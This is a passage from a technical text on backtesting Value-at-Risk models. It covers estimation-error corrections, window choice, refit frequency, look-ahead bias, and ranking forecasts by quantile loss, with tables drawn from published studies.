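| Rolling, m above 1 | 1 − 1/(2m) | 1 − 1/(3m) | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Expanding | 1 − ln(1 + m)/m | 2[1 − ln(1 + m)/m] | 0.64 | 1.28 |

With a fixed window, b grows without limit as the test gets longer, because the same estimation error affects every test day. With a rolling window, new data keep replacing the old, so errors partly average out. If the estimation window is much longer than the test, m is close to zero and the correction disappears under every scheme.

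For a correctly specified model fitted by maximum likelihood, C equals −V, so the correction is (b − 2a)V, which is positive for a fixed window, zero for an expanding one and negative for a rolling one. With constant volatility, normal returns and a test five times as long as the window, an uncorrected 5% test of the 97.5% VaR rejects a correct model about 20% of the time with a fixed window, 5% with an expanding one and between 2% and 3% with a rolling one. With a rolling window, the breach count varies less than a binomial count would, as it does with historical simulation over several years.

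Escanciano and Olmo calculated that, for a GARCH model with a fixed window of 250 days and 500 test days, estimation error can raise the rejection rate from the nominal 5% to as much as 14%. The effect was largest for VaRs at around 95% confidence. At 99%, they found the large-sample approximation inaccurate, so correcting for estimation error can't make the result of a short test reliable.

### Simulated rejection rates

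Barendse and his co-authors used the same factors and extended the method to joint tests, which check VaR and expected shortfall together. They simulated 1,000 return histories from a GARCH model, fitted the same model with a fixed window, and tested the forecasts at the 5% level. Since the model was correct, every rejection was an error. The table shows the results for normal returns and 97.5% confidence:

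| Estimation days | Test days | VaR count, uncorrected | VaR count, corrected | Joint test, uncorrected | Joint test, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 500 | 7% | 6% | 15% | 12% |
| 2,500 | 2,500 | 10% | 5% | 13% | 7% |
| 500 | 500 | 13% | 6% | 20% | 11% |
| 500 | 2,500 | 25% | 5% | 27% | 8% |

The distortion was largest when the test was five times as long as the estimation window. With fat-tailed returns and a 95% confidence level, this joint test rejected 36% of correct models, and the correction reduced that to 15%. The test of the number of VaR breaches alone rejected at most 26% of correct models before correction and 6% after. Another joint test, which gave more weight to days with high forecast volatility, still rejected up to 36% of correct models after correction.

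Correction also makes wrong models harder to detect, though Barendse and colleagues found that it lowered the rejection rate by no more than 10 to 15 percentage points.

Whether an analyst should apply the correction depends on the purpose of the test. The corrected test evaluates whether the model would be right if its parameters were known, which matters to a researcher choosing between models. A bank, however, bears the losses that follow from its actual forecasts. If a bad estimate makes its VaR too low every day, a rejection by the uncorrected test is correct, even though the model itself is sound.

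### FTSE 100 forecasts with three window lengths

Barendse and colleagues then tested 97.5% VaR forecasts for the FTSE 100 from rolling windows of 500, 1,000 and 2,500 days. They used GARCH, GJR-GARCH and HEAVY, a model that replaces the squared daily return with a volatility measure calculated from intraday prices. The crisis test covers 507 days from mid-2007 to mid-2009, and the long test covers 2,386 days from November 2009 to April 2019. The p-values below are for the VaR count alone, before and after correction for estimation error:

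| Model | Window | Crisis: breach rate | Crisis: p-values | Long test: breach rate | Long test: p-values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARCH | 500 | 4.7% | 0.02, 0.12 | 3.3% | 0.04, 0.31 |
| GARCH | 1,000 | 5.9% | 0.00, 0.02 | 3.1% | 0.08, 0.16 |
| GARCH | 2,500 | – | – | 3.4% | 0.02, 0.06 |
| GJR-GARCH | 500 | 6.9% | 0.00, 0.03 | 3.8% | 0.00, 0.06 |
| GJR-GARCH | 1,000 | 8.1% | 0.00, 0.00 | 3.2% | 0.05, 0.11 |
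| GJR-GARCH | 2,500 | – | – | 3.5% | 0.01, 0.03 |
| HEAVY | 500 | 4.5% | 0.03, 0.07 | 3.8% | 0.00, 0.01 |
| HEAVY | 1,000 | 5.5% | 0.00, 0.01 | 3.6% | 0.00, 0.04 |
| HEAVY | 2,500 | – | – | 3.6% | 0.01, 0.02 |

In the crisis, the shorter window lowered every model's breach rate by about one percentage point. The reduction is much smaller than in the volatility-doubling example because these models update their forecasts daily, whatever the window. In the long test, window length made little difference, and for GJR-GARCH and HEAVY the 500-day window produced slightly more breaches than the other windows.

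The correction often changed whether the test rejected a model. For the GARCH model with a 500-day window, it raised the p-value from below 0.05 to above 0.05 in both periods. In the joint test with expected shortfall, the same model's p-value rose from 0.06 to 0.19 in the crisis and from 0.12 to 0.60 in the long test.

These increases are surprising, because for a correct model with a rolling window the correction should slightly lower the p-values. The fitted models may be wrong, in which case C need not equal −V. Another possible explanation is an error in estimating C. By definition, C pairs a day's breach with the effect of the same day's return on the estimates, but the formula that Barendse and colleagues print for estimating it pairs days two days apart. This may be only a misprint, but if the calculations used the printed formula, the estimate of C would be close to zero and the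 corrected p-values would be too high.

Every model had too many breaches with every window in both periods. A corrected p-value above 0.05 does not show that the breach rate is correct.

### Windows that adapt to the data

A forecaster can use the data to choose W each day instead of fixing it in advance. In *A study on window-size selection for threshold and bootstrap value-at-risk models*, Smith and Huang used statistical tests for sudden changes in the data to decide where the window should start. Across six share indices on five continents, this gave more adequate risk predictions on average than a window of predetermined length.

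Li, Lyu and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting*, propose a method that looks for the longest window still consistent with recent data. For each candidate window, the forecaster

1. estimates the VaR from the whole window;
2. scores this VaR on the most recent days only, for example the last 50, with a loss function that is lowest on average for the right VaR;
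3. compares the score with that of the VaR that fits those recent days best;
4. rejects the window if the difference is larger than chance would explain.

The forecaster repeats the comparison for every shorter window and uses the longest candidate that passes them all. To estimate how large a difference in score chance could explain, the forecaster resamples the recent returns many times, re-estimates the VaR from each sample and takes the 90th percentile of the resulting differences. After a sudden change, long windows fail and the chosen window shrinks, then grows again as the market settles.

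In one simulation of 2,000 days, Li and his co-authors moved the mean loss abruptly from 1 to 2 halfway through, while the standard deviation stayed at 0.5. They forecast a 95% VaR from day 501 and added up the excess loss, which is the forecast's score minus the true VaR's score. The total, averaged over 1,000 repetitions, was 5.0 for the adaptive window, 7.8 for a 250-day window, 20.8 for a 750-day window and 35.4 for all past data. The longer windows had less noise, but their bias after the change outweighed this.

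When the mean changed gradually, which window did better depended on how the mean moved. In a simulation where it followed a sine curve, the adaptive window still did much better than the 250-day window, with an excess loss of 5.0 compared with 10.2. When the mean followed a random walk, the 250-day window did slightly better, with an excess loss of 4.9 compared with 5.4. The random walk usually moved less within 250 days than the sine curve did, so the fixed window was less out of date. Its estimates were also less noisy than those of the adaptive window.

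Li and colleagues also forecast VaR and expected shortfall for the S&P 500 from the end of 2006 to October 2025. They compared the methods by average loss, without counting breaches. Lower figures are better:

| Period | Adaptive | 250 days | 500 days | 750 days | All past data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2025 | 2.26 | 2.36 | 2.41 | 2.42 | 2.44 |
| 2008 financial crisis | 3.25 | 3.66 | 3.83 | 4.04 | 4.18 |
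| COVID-19 pandemic | 4.05 | 4.18 | 4.11 | 4.22 | 4.14 |
| 2025 tariffs | 2.31 | 2.39 | 2.40 | 2.30 | 2.33 |

The adaptive window's loss was about 4% lower than the 250-day window's over the whole period and 11% lower in the financial crisis. The best conventional window was 250 days in 2008, 500 days in the pandemic and 750 days in 2025, when it also slightly beat the adaptive one. The financial crisis lasted long enough for a short window to fill with turbulent days. The 2025 turbulence was brief, so a window that adapted to it soon overestimated risk.

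### Separate windows for volatility and the multiplier

A forecaster can also use a short window for the volatility forecast and a long one for the quantile multiplier. *A Generic Nonparametric Value-at-Risk Estimator for High Dimensions* (Sun, 2026) does this for portfolios of 49 futures contracts, including share indices, bonds, metals and farm products. It applies filtered historical simulation to each contract, using the contract's volatility over the preceding 14, 30 or 45 days to rescale past returns to current conditions. It then applies today's positions to the rescaled returns to get a distribution of possible portfolio results, and takes the 99% VaR from it.

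Sun tested 500 portfolios with random long and short positions, drawn anew each day. The table shows the median breach rate for each combination of windows:

| Window for volatility | 1,260 days of rescaled returns | 2,520 days | All past data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.97% | 0.90% | 0.94% |
| 30 days | 1.06% | 0.99% | 1.03% |
| 45 days | 1.09% | 1.04% | 1.04% |

A 14-day volatility estimate is very noisy, but it doesn't cause too many breaches because the past volatilities used to rescale returns are just as noisy. That noise gives the rescaled returns fatter tails, which raises the multiplier enough to compensate. Sun also measured volatility from each day's price range, which is more precise than using closing prices alone.

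The median breach rates do not show how widely the windows differed in turbulent markets. In March 2020, the 14-day version had breaches on about 3% of days, averaged over the portfolios, while the longer volatility windows peaked at 6% and 8%. Even a one-day delay in the data raised the 14-day version's breach rate in its worst months from 2.5–3.0% to 3.0–3.5%.

The 500 portfolios hold the same contracts on the same days, so they are not 500 independent tests. Their random positions make the task easier than it would be for many real portfolios. When share prices collapse, gains on one contract may offset losses on another, whereas a fund that only buys shares has no such protection.

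### Calm and turbulent test periods

The verdict on a VaR can also change with the dates of the test. Suppose again that volatility is 1% for years, doubles for one year of 250 days and then returns to 1%. Based on average variances, a 99% VaR has the following expected breaches:

| Method | Turbulent year | Following calm year |
|---|---|---|
| Correct forecast | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| EWMA, λ = 0.94 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
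| Rolling, 250 days | 10.8 | 0.3 |
| Rolling, 1,000 days | 22.1 | 0.3 |

The 250-day window would typically put a bank in the Basel red zone in the turbulent year and in the green zone a year later. If the test covers both years and three ordinary ones, the expected total is about 19 breaches, compared with 12.5 for an accurate model. Kupiec's test does not reject 19 breaches in 1,250 days, so adding calm years can turn a clear rejection into a pass.

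For the FTSE 100, the test of the VaR breach count rejected the forecasts from the GARCH model with a 1,000-day window at the 5% level in the crisis but not in the long test, with or without the correction. An analyst who saw only the long test would have had no warning that the breach rate could reach 5.9%.

Chance alone can also make one test year look different from the next. Escanciano and Olmo tested a GARCH model on the S&P 500 in five successive years, from about February 2001 to February 2006. For each year, they used the preceding 250 days as a fixed estimation window.

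| Test year | Breaches of the 99% VaR (2.5 expected) | Breaches of the 95% VaR (12.5 expected) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 16 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 14 |
| 5 | 1 | 8 |

For the 95% VaR, the uncorrected z statistic rejected the model only in the third year, when it was −2.47. The corrected statistic was −1.73, and Escanciano and Olmo call the rejection spurious. A correct model would fail at least one of five independent tests at the 5% level about 23% of the time, so a single rejection is weak evidence even without the correction. Over all five years, there were 56 breaches against an expected 62.5, a difference well within the range of chance.

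Still, a VaR with four breaches in 2003 instead of the expected 12.5 was probably too high. The forecaster had estimated the model on data from 2002, when share prices were more volatile. The correction shows that estimation error could explain the shortage of breaches, but it doesn't make the forecasts more accurate.

An analyst can reduce the influence of the dates by choosing the test period before seeing the results and by reporting calm and turbulent periods both separately and together. Varying the estimation window and the test period also helps. Nieto and Ruiz did this in a survey of VaR methods, cited by Argyropoulos and Panopoulou, and found that accuracy differed considerably between methods. The most competitive were relatively simple models that let bad news raise volatility more than good news and allowed for asymmetric returns.

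## How often the model is refitted

After choosing an estimation window, a forecaster must decide how often to refit the model. Danielsson's backtest loop refits the model every day, whereas Engle fitted his once and kept the parameters for more than a year. For GARCH models the choice usually matters little, as long as the forecaster still updates the forecast every day.

### Updating, refitting and changing the model

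Three different changes can happen during a backtest:

- In an update, the forecaster puts the latest return into the model and calculates tomorrow's forecast with the same parameters.
- In a refit, the forecaster re-estimates the parameters, such as ω, α and β in GARCH(1,1), from newer returns.
- In a change of model, the forecaster replaces the equation, the return distribution or a setting such as the window length.

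Take a GARCH(1,1) model with a long-run volatility of 1% and the weights from Engle's example: 0.02 on the long-run variance, 0.90 on today's forecast and 0.08 on today's squared surprise. The forecast for today was 1%, and the price falls by 4%. The new variance is

0.02 × 1 + 0.90 × 1 + 0.08 × 16 = 2.20,

so the volatility forecast rises to 1.48%. With a normal distribution, the 99% VaR rises overnight from 2.33% to 3.45%, although nobody has refitted anything.

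Suppose a refit had changed the weights to 0.02, 0.88 and 0.10. The same fall would then give a forecast of 1.58%, about 7% higher. After a fall of 1%, both sets of weights would give the same forecast, so small changes in the parameters matter mainly after large surprises. These changes also build up slowly, because two 1,000-day windows that end a day apart share 999 returns. A quarter of 63 trading days replaces only 6% of such a window.

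Historical simulation and an equally weighted standard deviation have no update separate from refitting. If the analyst recalculates them once a quarter, the VaR doesn't change during the quarter. The table shows what happens if volatility rises from 1% to 2% just after the last calculation. As before, it assumes normal returns and uses average variances.

| Method | Volatility forecast after 63 days | Expected breaches of the 99% VaR in 63 days |
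|---|---|---|
| Correct forecast | 2.00% | 0.6 |
| GARCH, fixed parameters, daily update | 1.84% | 1.6 |
| 250-day standard deviation, recalculated daily | 1.33% | 5.6 |
| 250-day standard deviation, not recalculated | 1.00% | 7.7 |

The GARCH forecast levels off at 1.84% because the old long-run variance keeps its weight of 2%. Losses then exceed the VaR on 1.6% of days, and only a refit can remove this error. The error would be much larger if the model's persistence, α + β, were lower. With weights of 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, the forecast would level off at 1.41%, and losses would exceed the VaR on 5% of days until the next refit.

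### Refitting GARCH models for S&P 500 shares

The main evidence on refitting comes from Ardia and Hoogerheide's *GARCH Models for Daily Stock Returns* (2013). They used daily returns from 2000 to 2012 on the companies in the S&P 500. They re-estimated several common GARCH models daily, weekly, monthly or quarterly, and forecast one-day VaR and expected shortfall at 95% and 99% confidence. For each share, they applied Christoffersen's conditional coverage test to the VaR and a separate test to the expected shortfall. They then estimated the percentage of shares with correct forecasts, allowing for the false results that come with testing hundreds of shares.

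Ardia and Hoogerheide (2014), in *Estimation frequency of GARCH-type models*, found no difference between daily and weekly refits and only a marginal disadvantage for monthly and quarterly ones. In an earlier version of the paper, daily refits improved the results only marginally over weekly, monthly or quarterly ones, and the 90% confidence bands overlapped.

The choice of return distribution mattered much more than how often the model was refitted. An asymmetric GARCH model gave correct forecasts for an estimated 90% to 95% of the shares when it used a kernel density, a smooth curve that takes its shape from the data. With a normal or Student-t distribution, the forecasts were substantially and significantly worse, especially for expected shortfall. A model with a better distribution therefore beat a simpler model that was refitted daily, even when the first was refitted infrequently.

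This fits the earlier finding that breach tests are more sensitive to the distribution than to the volatility model, since the errors from slightly outdated values of α and β partly cancel over time. Overlapping confidence bands don't prove that the refitting schedules are equally good, and Christoffersen's test has little power at 99%. But a large benefit from daily refits should have been visible across so many shares.

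The parameters themselves were far from constant. In a companion study, Ardia and Hoogerheide (2013), in *Cross-Sectional Distribution of GARCH Coefficients Across S&P 500 Constituents*, fitted the GJR-GARCH model to 406 shares in rolling windows of 500 days. Its variance equation is

σ²ₜ₊₁ = ω + (α + γIₜ)uₜ² + βσ²ₜ,

where uₜ is the day's surprise and Iₜ is 1 if the surprise is negative or zero and 0 otherwise. Persistence in this model is α + γ/2 + β. The estimated long-run variance was high after the dot-com bubble and highest in the financial crisis. In the crisis, persistence also moved close to one for almost all shares. At that point the model hardly pulls its forecast back towards a long-run level, so the forecast can follow returns to a new level without a refit.

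The small difference between daily and quarterly refits does not justify never refitting, because the parameters changed so much over twelve years. The result also does not carry over to every kind of model. GARCH has few parameters, its persistence is usually high, and its forecasts adapt to new returns mainly through the daily update. A model without these properties may depend much more on refitting.

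### Refitting a hidden Markov model

*Continuous Hidden Markov Models for Equity Returns* (Alswaidan, Jin and Varner, 2026) tests a model with many more parameters. A hidden Markov model assumes that the market is always in one of several unobserved states, each with its own distribution of returns, and moves between them with fixed probabilities. After each day's return, the forecaster revises the probability of each state according to how well that state explains it. Tomorrow's forecast distribution is the average of the state distributions, weighted by each state's probability for tomorrow, and the VaR is a quantile of this average.

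The study fitted the model to ten years of returns on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, and tested it on 572 days from January 2024 to April 2026. One version kept the parameters fixed and updated only the state probabilities, while another also refitted the parameters every 63 days. With normal distributions, the model has 12 parameters for three states and 342 for 18 states. The p-values below are for Christoffersen's combined test. A correct model would have about 29 breaches of the 95% VaR and six of the 99% VaR.

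| States | Refit | 95% VaR: breaches | Rate | p-value | 99% VaR: breaches | Rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Never | 35 | 6.12% | 0.49 | 9 | 1.57% | 0.14 |
| 3 | Every 63 days | 29 | 5.07% | 0.91 | 6 | 1.05% | 0.14 |
| 18 | Never | 26 | 4.55% | 0.68 | 9 | 1.57% | 0.14 |
| 18 | Every 63 days | 19 | 3.32% | 0.052 | 6 | 1.05% | 0.14 |

Refitting brought the number of breaches almost exactly to the target for the three-state model at both levels and for the 18-state model at 99%. At 95%, however, it turned the 18-state model's slight shortage of breaches into a large one, with only 19 breaches. Kupiec's statistic for 19 breaches is 3.83, just below the cut-off of 3.84, so one fewer breach would have led to rejection.

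Refitting a model on newer data can move its breach rate away from the target, because the rate is an average in which forecast errors can offset each other. Suppose that returns are normal and that a volatility forecast is 20% too low on a third of days and 20% too high on the rest. Losses then exceed the 95% VaR on 4.7% of days, close to the 5% target. If a refit corrects the forecasts that were too low and leaves the others alone, the rate falls to 3.3%, much further from the target, even though no forecast has become worse.

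The shorter window may be a simpler explanation for the 18-state model's result. When Alswaidan and colleagues refitted the models, they also cut the window from ten years to five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of refitting. The shorter windows left out the mostly calm years before 2019. All of them included the fall in share prices in 2022, and the early ones also included the crash of 2020. The median 95% VaR rose by 9% with three states and by 4% with 18. The increase helped the three-state model, whose VaR had been too low, but the 18-state model already had slightly too few breaches.

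Refitting more often didn't help in a sudden crisis. In a separate test on 2020, the three-state model, fitted to the previous five years, had 23 breaches of the 95% VaR when about 13 were expected. It still failed the combined test for that year with monthly or weekly refits, and monthly refits caused new failures in other years. A crash that lasts a few weeks adds few days to a five-year window, so the model's estimates change slowly even with weekly refits.

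For 30 shares, Alswaidan and colleagues measured the pass rate, the percentage of return histories simulated from the model whose distribution was similar to that of the later returns. Quarterly refits raised the median pass rate of the three-state model from 69% to 85%. With 18 states, the rate for Eli Lilly rose from 8% to 84%, but Disney's fell from 96% to 48%. They explain that shares whose later returns resembled the full ten years lost useful data when the model was refitted on a shorter window. They suggest refitting only when a monitoring statistic shows that returns have changed. These pass rates describe the overall distribution of returns, so they are only indirect evidence about daily VaR forecasts.

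### Monthly refits for portfolios of funds

He and Rachev (2026), in *When Does Learning Improve Correlation Mixtures for Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall?*, separated updates, refits and model choice. They forecast a 97.5% VaR for four portfolios of exchange-traded funds on 3,772 days from 2011 to 2025. They refitted the GARCH models and the tail of the return distribution monthly, using the latest 756 days, and updated volatilities and correlations daily between refits.

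They estimated correlations in two ways, one with equal weights on all 756 days and one with weights that fall exponentially for older days. Both used the same volatility forecasts, distribution and refit dates. For a portfolio of 60% US shares and 40% bonds, losses exceeded the VaR on 3.13% of days with equal weights and 2.68% with exponential weights, or about 118 and 101 breaches against an expected 94. Kupiec's test rejects the first count but not the second. The exponential weights, which respond faster to each day's new data, therefore made a clear difference even though the model was refitted on the same dates.

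He and Rachev also trained a machine-learning model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, to choose the mixture of the two correlation estimates. They retrained it every month on all data since 2008. For the same portfolio, its breach rate was 2.78%, compared with 2.84% for a fixed half-and-half mixture, a difference of about two breaches in 15 years. Tests of forecast accuracy were also inconclusive. He and Rachev didn't vary the refit frequency, so we can't tell from their results whether monthly refits were better than quarterly ones.

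### When refitting should matter

Refitting should help most after a lasting change in how volatility behaves. If a company's long-run volatility doubles after a merger, the forecasts from a GARCH model with low persistence will keep reverting to the old level. There is less reason to refit after a temporary rise in volatility, since the daily update can adjust the forecast and the new parameters may soon be out of date.

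Window length also determines how much a refit can change the model's parameters. A quarter's returns replace 25% of a 250-day window but only 2.5% of a 2,500-day one. A model fitted to a short window therefore goes out of date sooner, but part of every change in its parameters is noise.

The estimates get noisier as the number of parameters grows. A five-year window contains 105 days for each parameter of the three-state model, but fewer than four for each parameter of the 18-state model. Refitting more often only makes the VaR move with each new set of estimates, because the window still holds the same number of observations.

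The numerical search for the best parameters can also make the VaR jump when the market hasn't changed. If several sets of parameters fit almost equally well, the search may find a different one at each refit. Starting the search from several points, as He and Rachev did for two of their models, reduces this risk. The search can also fail. Across the three window lengths they tried, 20 estimation attempts failed, and on five refit dates with the 504-day window they had to keep the previous parameters.

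Training time can be a reason to refit machine-learning models less often. In He and Rachev's study, the learned mixture took 1.6 to 5.3 times as much computing time per day as the fixed mixture, mostly because of training. But the extra time was only about two minutes for all 180 monthly refits of a portfolio, so daily refits would have been practical. Daily refits over 15 years may not be practical for a large neural network that takes hours to train. The forecaster can then retrain it quarterly or yearly and still give it new data every day, provided its inputs include recent returns or volatility.

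### Later data in the backtest

A refit schedule reproduces real forecasting only if each forecast uses no data from after the date it is made. The most obvious mistake is to fit the parameters once to the whole record, including the test period. Suppose that volatility is 1% for 1,000 days and 2% for the next 1,000, which form the test period. A forecast based on the average variance of the first half gives breaches of the 99% VaR on 12% of test days. Using the average variance of the whole record lowers the rate to 3.3%, but only because the forecast now draws on the test data, and the method is no better. The error is usually smaller for a GARCH model, because most of the movement in its volatility forecasts comes from the daily update. However, a quantile multiplier estimated from the whole record affects the VaR on every day.

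Scaling can also let later data into the forecasts, though less visibly. Many machine-learning methods need inputs of similar size, so the forecaster subtracts each input's mean and divides by its standard deviation. If the mean and standard deviation are calculated from the whole record, the scaled inputs for 2019 depend on the turbulence of 2020. For the models that needed scaling, He and Rachev calculated both figures from the training data available at each refit. They used test-period data to scale one quantity, but only when testing the finished forecasts, so this could not change any VaR.

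The choice of assets can have the same problem. Ardia and Hoogerheide's companion study used the companies that were in the S&P 500 in June 2012. Nobody could have chosen that list in 2000, and it leaves out companies that had failed by 2012. The study by He and Rachev likewise used only funds that survived.

Tuning on the test period is harder to detect, because each forecast may still use only earlier returns. An earlier draft by Alswaidan and colleagues used 18 states, partly because of how well the model matched returns in 2024–2026, the period they later used to test the VaR. They then chose again using data up to the beginning of 2024. Three states came out best on four of the six criteria, six states on one and nine states on one. They made three states their standard and kept the 18-state model for comparison, but its breach rate of 4.55% is not a fully independent test result.

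He and Rachev fixed their model settings with data from 2010, before the test began, but acknowledge that they had examined the later outcomes during their research. Once researchers have seen a period, no refit schedule can turn it into a test on unseen data. Such a test requires data that arrive after they have fixed the method.

### A schedule that keeps later data out

He and Rachev's dates show how a forecaster can divide a record. They used returns from before 2008 to start the risk models, 2008 and 2009 for the first training of the machine-learning model, 2010 to choose its settings, and 2011 to 2025 for the test. A forecaster can apply the same principle as follows:

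1. Before looking at the test period, choose the model, window, distribution and refit interval on earlier validation data, and write them down.
2. On each refit date, estimate everything from data up to the previous close. This includes the scaling of inputs and the quantile multiplier as well as the volatility parameters. For a ten-day VaR, leave out ten-day returns that have not yet ended.
3. On every day until the next refit, update the forecast with the latest return and record the VaR before observing the next one.
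4. If a refit fails, keep the last successful parameters and report the failure.
5. Repeat the test with another refit interval but the same window, so that any difference comes from refitting alone. Report both results, and do not replace the original interval because the other one produced a better count.

The forecaster can check the second and third steps by deleting all data after some date and running the program again. Every forecast up to that date should stay the same. When He and Rachev did this at three dates for 260 forecasts, the largest difference in VaR was about 3 parts in 100 billion. The check can show whether the calculations used later data, but not whether someone chose the settings after seeing the results.

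## Comparing several forecasts: loss functions and many tests

Ranking backtested models by how close each breach count came to pT can pick the wrong model, as Nolde and Ziegel (2017) show in *Elicitability and backtesting*. They simulated returns from a fat-tailed GARCH process and compared four forecasters of the 99% VaR. The "magician" knows the process and gives the correct VaR every day. The three "historians" use historical simulation with windows of different lengths. The table also gives each forecaster's average score under a loss function, where lower is better.

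| Forecaster | Breach rate, 5,000 days | Score, 5,000 days | Breach rate, 95,000 days | Score, 95,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magician | 1.08% | 0.0275 | 1.04% | 0.0309 |
| Historian, 250 days | 1.42% | 0.0303 | 1.57% | 0.0427 |
| Historian, 500 days | 1.20% | 0.0309 | 1.34% | 0.0428 |
| Historian, 1,000 days | 0.96% | 0.0302 | 1.16% | 0.0429 |

Over 5,000 days, the historian with the longest window had 48 breaches and the magician had 54, against an expected 50. The breach count for a correct VaR has a standard deviation of 7 over that period, so the historian came closer by luck. The magician had the best breach rate over 95,000 days, but that is 380 years of trading. The score ranked the magician first in both tests.

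P-values don't rank models either. In a long test of a correct VaR, the p-value is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so 0.9 is no better than 0.3. Nolde and Ziegel's second simulation illustrates this. They fitted GARCH models to rolling windows of 500 days, assuming different return distributions, and then estimated the 99% quantile in several ways. The true distribution was a skewed Student-t. The table shows six of the ten methods, tested on 5,000 days:

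| Distribution assumed in fitting | Source of the multiplier | Breach rate | p-value | Score | Rank by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (true process known) | True distribution | 0.9% | 0.36 | 1.661 | 1 |
| Skewed Student-t | Extreme value theory | 0.9% | 0.55 | 1.693 | 2 |
| Student-t | Extreme value theory | 1.0% | 0.89 | 1.706 | 4 |
| Normal | Extreme value theory | 1.0% | 1.00 | 1.712 | 5 |
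| Normal | Past standardised returns | 1.1% | 0.42 | 1.740 | 8 |
| Normal | Normal distribution | 2.5% | 0.00 | 1.865 | 10 |

The fourth method had a p-value of 1.00 because it happened to have exactly 50 breaches. It assumed the wrong distribution when fitting the volatility model, and four other methods had better scores.

### Quantile loss

The score in both simulations is a version of the quantile loss. Write L for the day's portfolio loss, −r. The quantile loss for that day is

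p(VaR − L) if L is at most the VaR, and

(1 − p)(L − VaR) if L exceeds it.

For a 99% VaR, every percentage point by which the VaR exceeds the day's loss adds 0.01 to the score, and every percentage point of loss beyond the VaR adds 0.99.

These weights make the true quantile the best forecast on average. Suppose the current VaR has a breach probability of q, and the forecaster raises it by a tiny amount d. On days without a breach, the score rises by pd. On days with one, it falls by (1 − p)d. The expected change is

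(1 − q)pd − q(1 − p)d = (p − q)d.

If q is above p, raising the VaR reduces the expected score, and if q is below p, lowering the VaR reduces it. The expected score is therefore lowest when q equals p, which is the definition of a correct VaR.

The following example uses a 90% VaR over ten days, so each forecaster should have one breach. Forecaster A sets the same VaR every day. Forecaster B sets a lower VaR on the first five days, which are calm, and a higher one on the last five. All figures except the day numbers are percentages.

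| Day | Loss | VaR, A | Quantile loss, A | VaR, B | Quantile loss, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.18 | 1.0 | 0.08 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.11 | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| 4 | −0.3 | 2.0 | 0.23 | 1.0 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.16 | 1.0 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 0.10 |
| 7 | −2.0 | 2.0 | 0.40 | 2.5 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.90 | 2.5 | 0.45 |
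| 9 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 0.30 | 2.5 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.12 | 2.5 | 0.17 |
| Total | | | 2.70 | | 1.95 |

Both forecasters have one breach, on day 8, but B's total is 28% lower. This is because B's VaR was smaller on calm days and the loss on day 8 exceeded B's VaR by less than it exceeded A's.

The quantile loss also penalizes the two forecasters from the section on clustering who had the right breach rate despite poor forecasts. The constant VaR of 4.11%, which ignores whether volatility is 1% or 2%, has an expected quantile loss about 21% above the correct VaR's. The random forecaster, who switches between −50% and +50%, has an average quantile loss of 0.99, compared with 0.027 for a correct VaR when returns are normal and volatility is 1%.

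If returns are normal, a volatility forecast that is always 20% too low raises the expected quantile loss of the 99% VaR by 16%, and one that is always 20% too high raises it by 8%. For errors of 10%, the increases are only 3% and 2%, so distinguishing two fairly good forecasts takes a long test. Nolde and Ziegel found that rankings needed at least 1,000 test days to become reasonably stable.

### Validation and comparative backtests

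All the tests in the earlier sections are validation backtests, which Nolde and Ziegel call traditional. Their null hypothesis is that the VaR is correct, and they reject it only if the evidence against it is strong enough. A comparative backtest compares forecasts to see which predicts better. It needs a loss function that the correct forecast minimises on average, such as the quantile loss.

To run one, the analyst subtracts the standard model's quantile loss from that of the bank's model on each day. The Diebold–Mariano statistic is the average of these differences divided by its standard error, which should allow for correlation between days. At the 5% level, the result falls into one of three zones:

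- Green, below −1.64: the bank's model is significantly better than the standard model.
- Yellow, between −1.64 and 1.64: the evidence doesn't settle which is better.
- Red, above 1.64: the bank's model is significantly worse.

The Basel zones, by contrast, test only whether there are too many breaches, at two levels of strictness. They also put a bank in the green zone unless there is evidence against its model. In the comparative version, a bank reaches the green zone only if it provides evidence in favor of its model, so the chance of approving an inferior model is at most about 5%.

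Comparative and validation tests detect different errors. Suppose returns are normal and the standard model is exactly right. Over 1,000 days, the comparative test would almost always put the constant VaR of 4.11% in the red zone, but Kupiec's test would reject it about as rarely as it rejects a correct model. If a volatility forecast is always 20% too low, the comparative test would put it in the red zone only about three times in four, while Kupiec's test would reject it more than 99% of the time.

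Nolde and Ziegel also compared six methods on the NASDAQ Composite index over 10,920 days up to May 2016. The GARCH model with a normal multiplier had breaches on 2.3% of days and was in the red zone against every other method. The two methods using extreme value theory had the best scores, 3.565 and 3.568, and breach rates of 1.1% and 1.2%. The scores and breach counts largely agreed in this comparison.

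They recommend that regulators first apply a validation test and then compare each model that passes with a standard one, such as filtered historical simulation based on a GARCH model with skewed, fat-tailed returns. The Basel standardised approach can't serve as this benchmark, because it produces a capital requirement but no risk forecast. The proposal would reward banks for accuracy, but the comparison would need several years of data, whereas the current breach count uses one. A green result would also mean little if the standard model were poor.

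An encompassing test checks whether a second forecast adds anything to the first. The analyst finds the combination of the two with the lowest loss and tests whether it puts all the weight on the first. Dimitriadis, Liu and Schnaitmann (2020), in *Encompassing Tests for Value at Risk and Expected Shortfall Multi-Step Forecasts*, applied such tests to VaR and expected shortfall together. In their simulations, results for long horizons such as ten days were unreliable with fewer than 1,000 test days.

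### Miscalibration and discrimination

A score shows which forecast did better but not why. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, split it into parts and provide tests for the differences between forecasts. For a VaR, the calculation has three steps:

1. Calculate the average quantile loss of the original forecasts.
2. Fit a straight line that predicts the quantile of returns from the VaR forecast, and score the corrected forecasts on that line.
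3. Score the best constant VaR for the whole test period.

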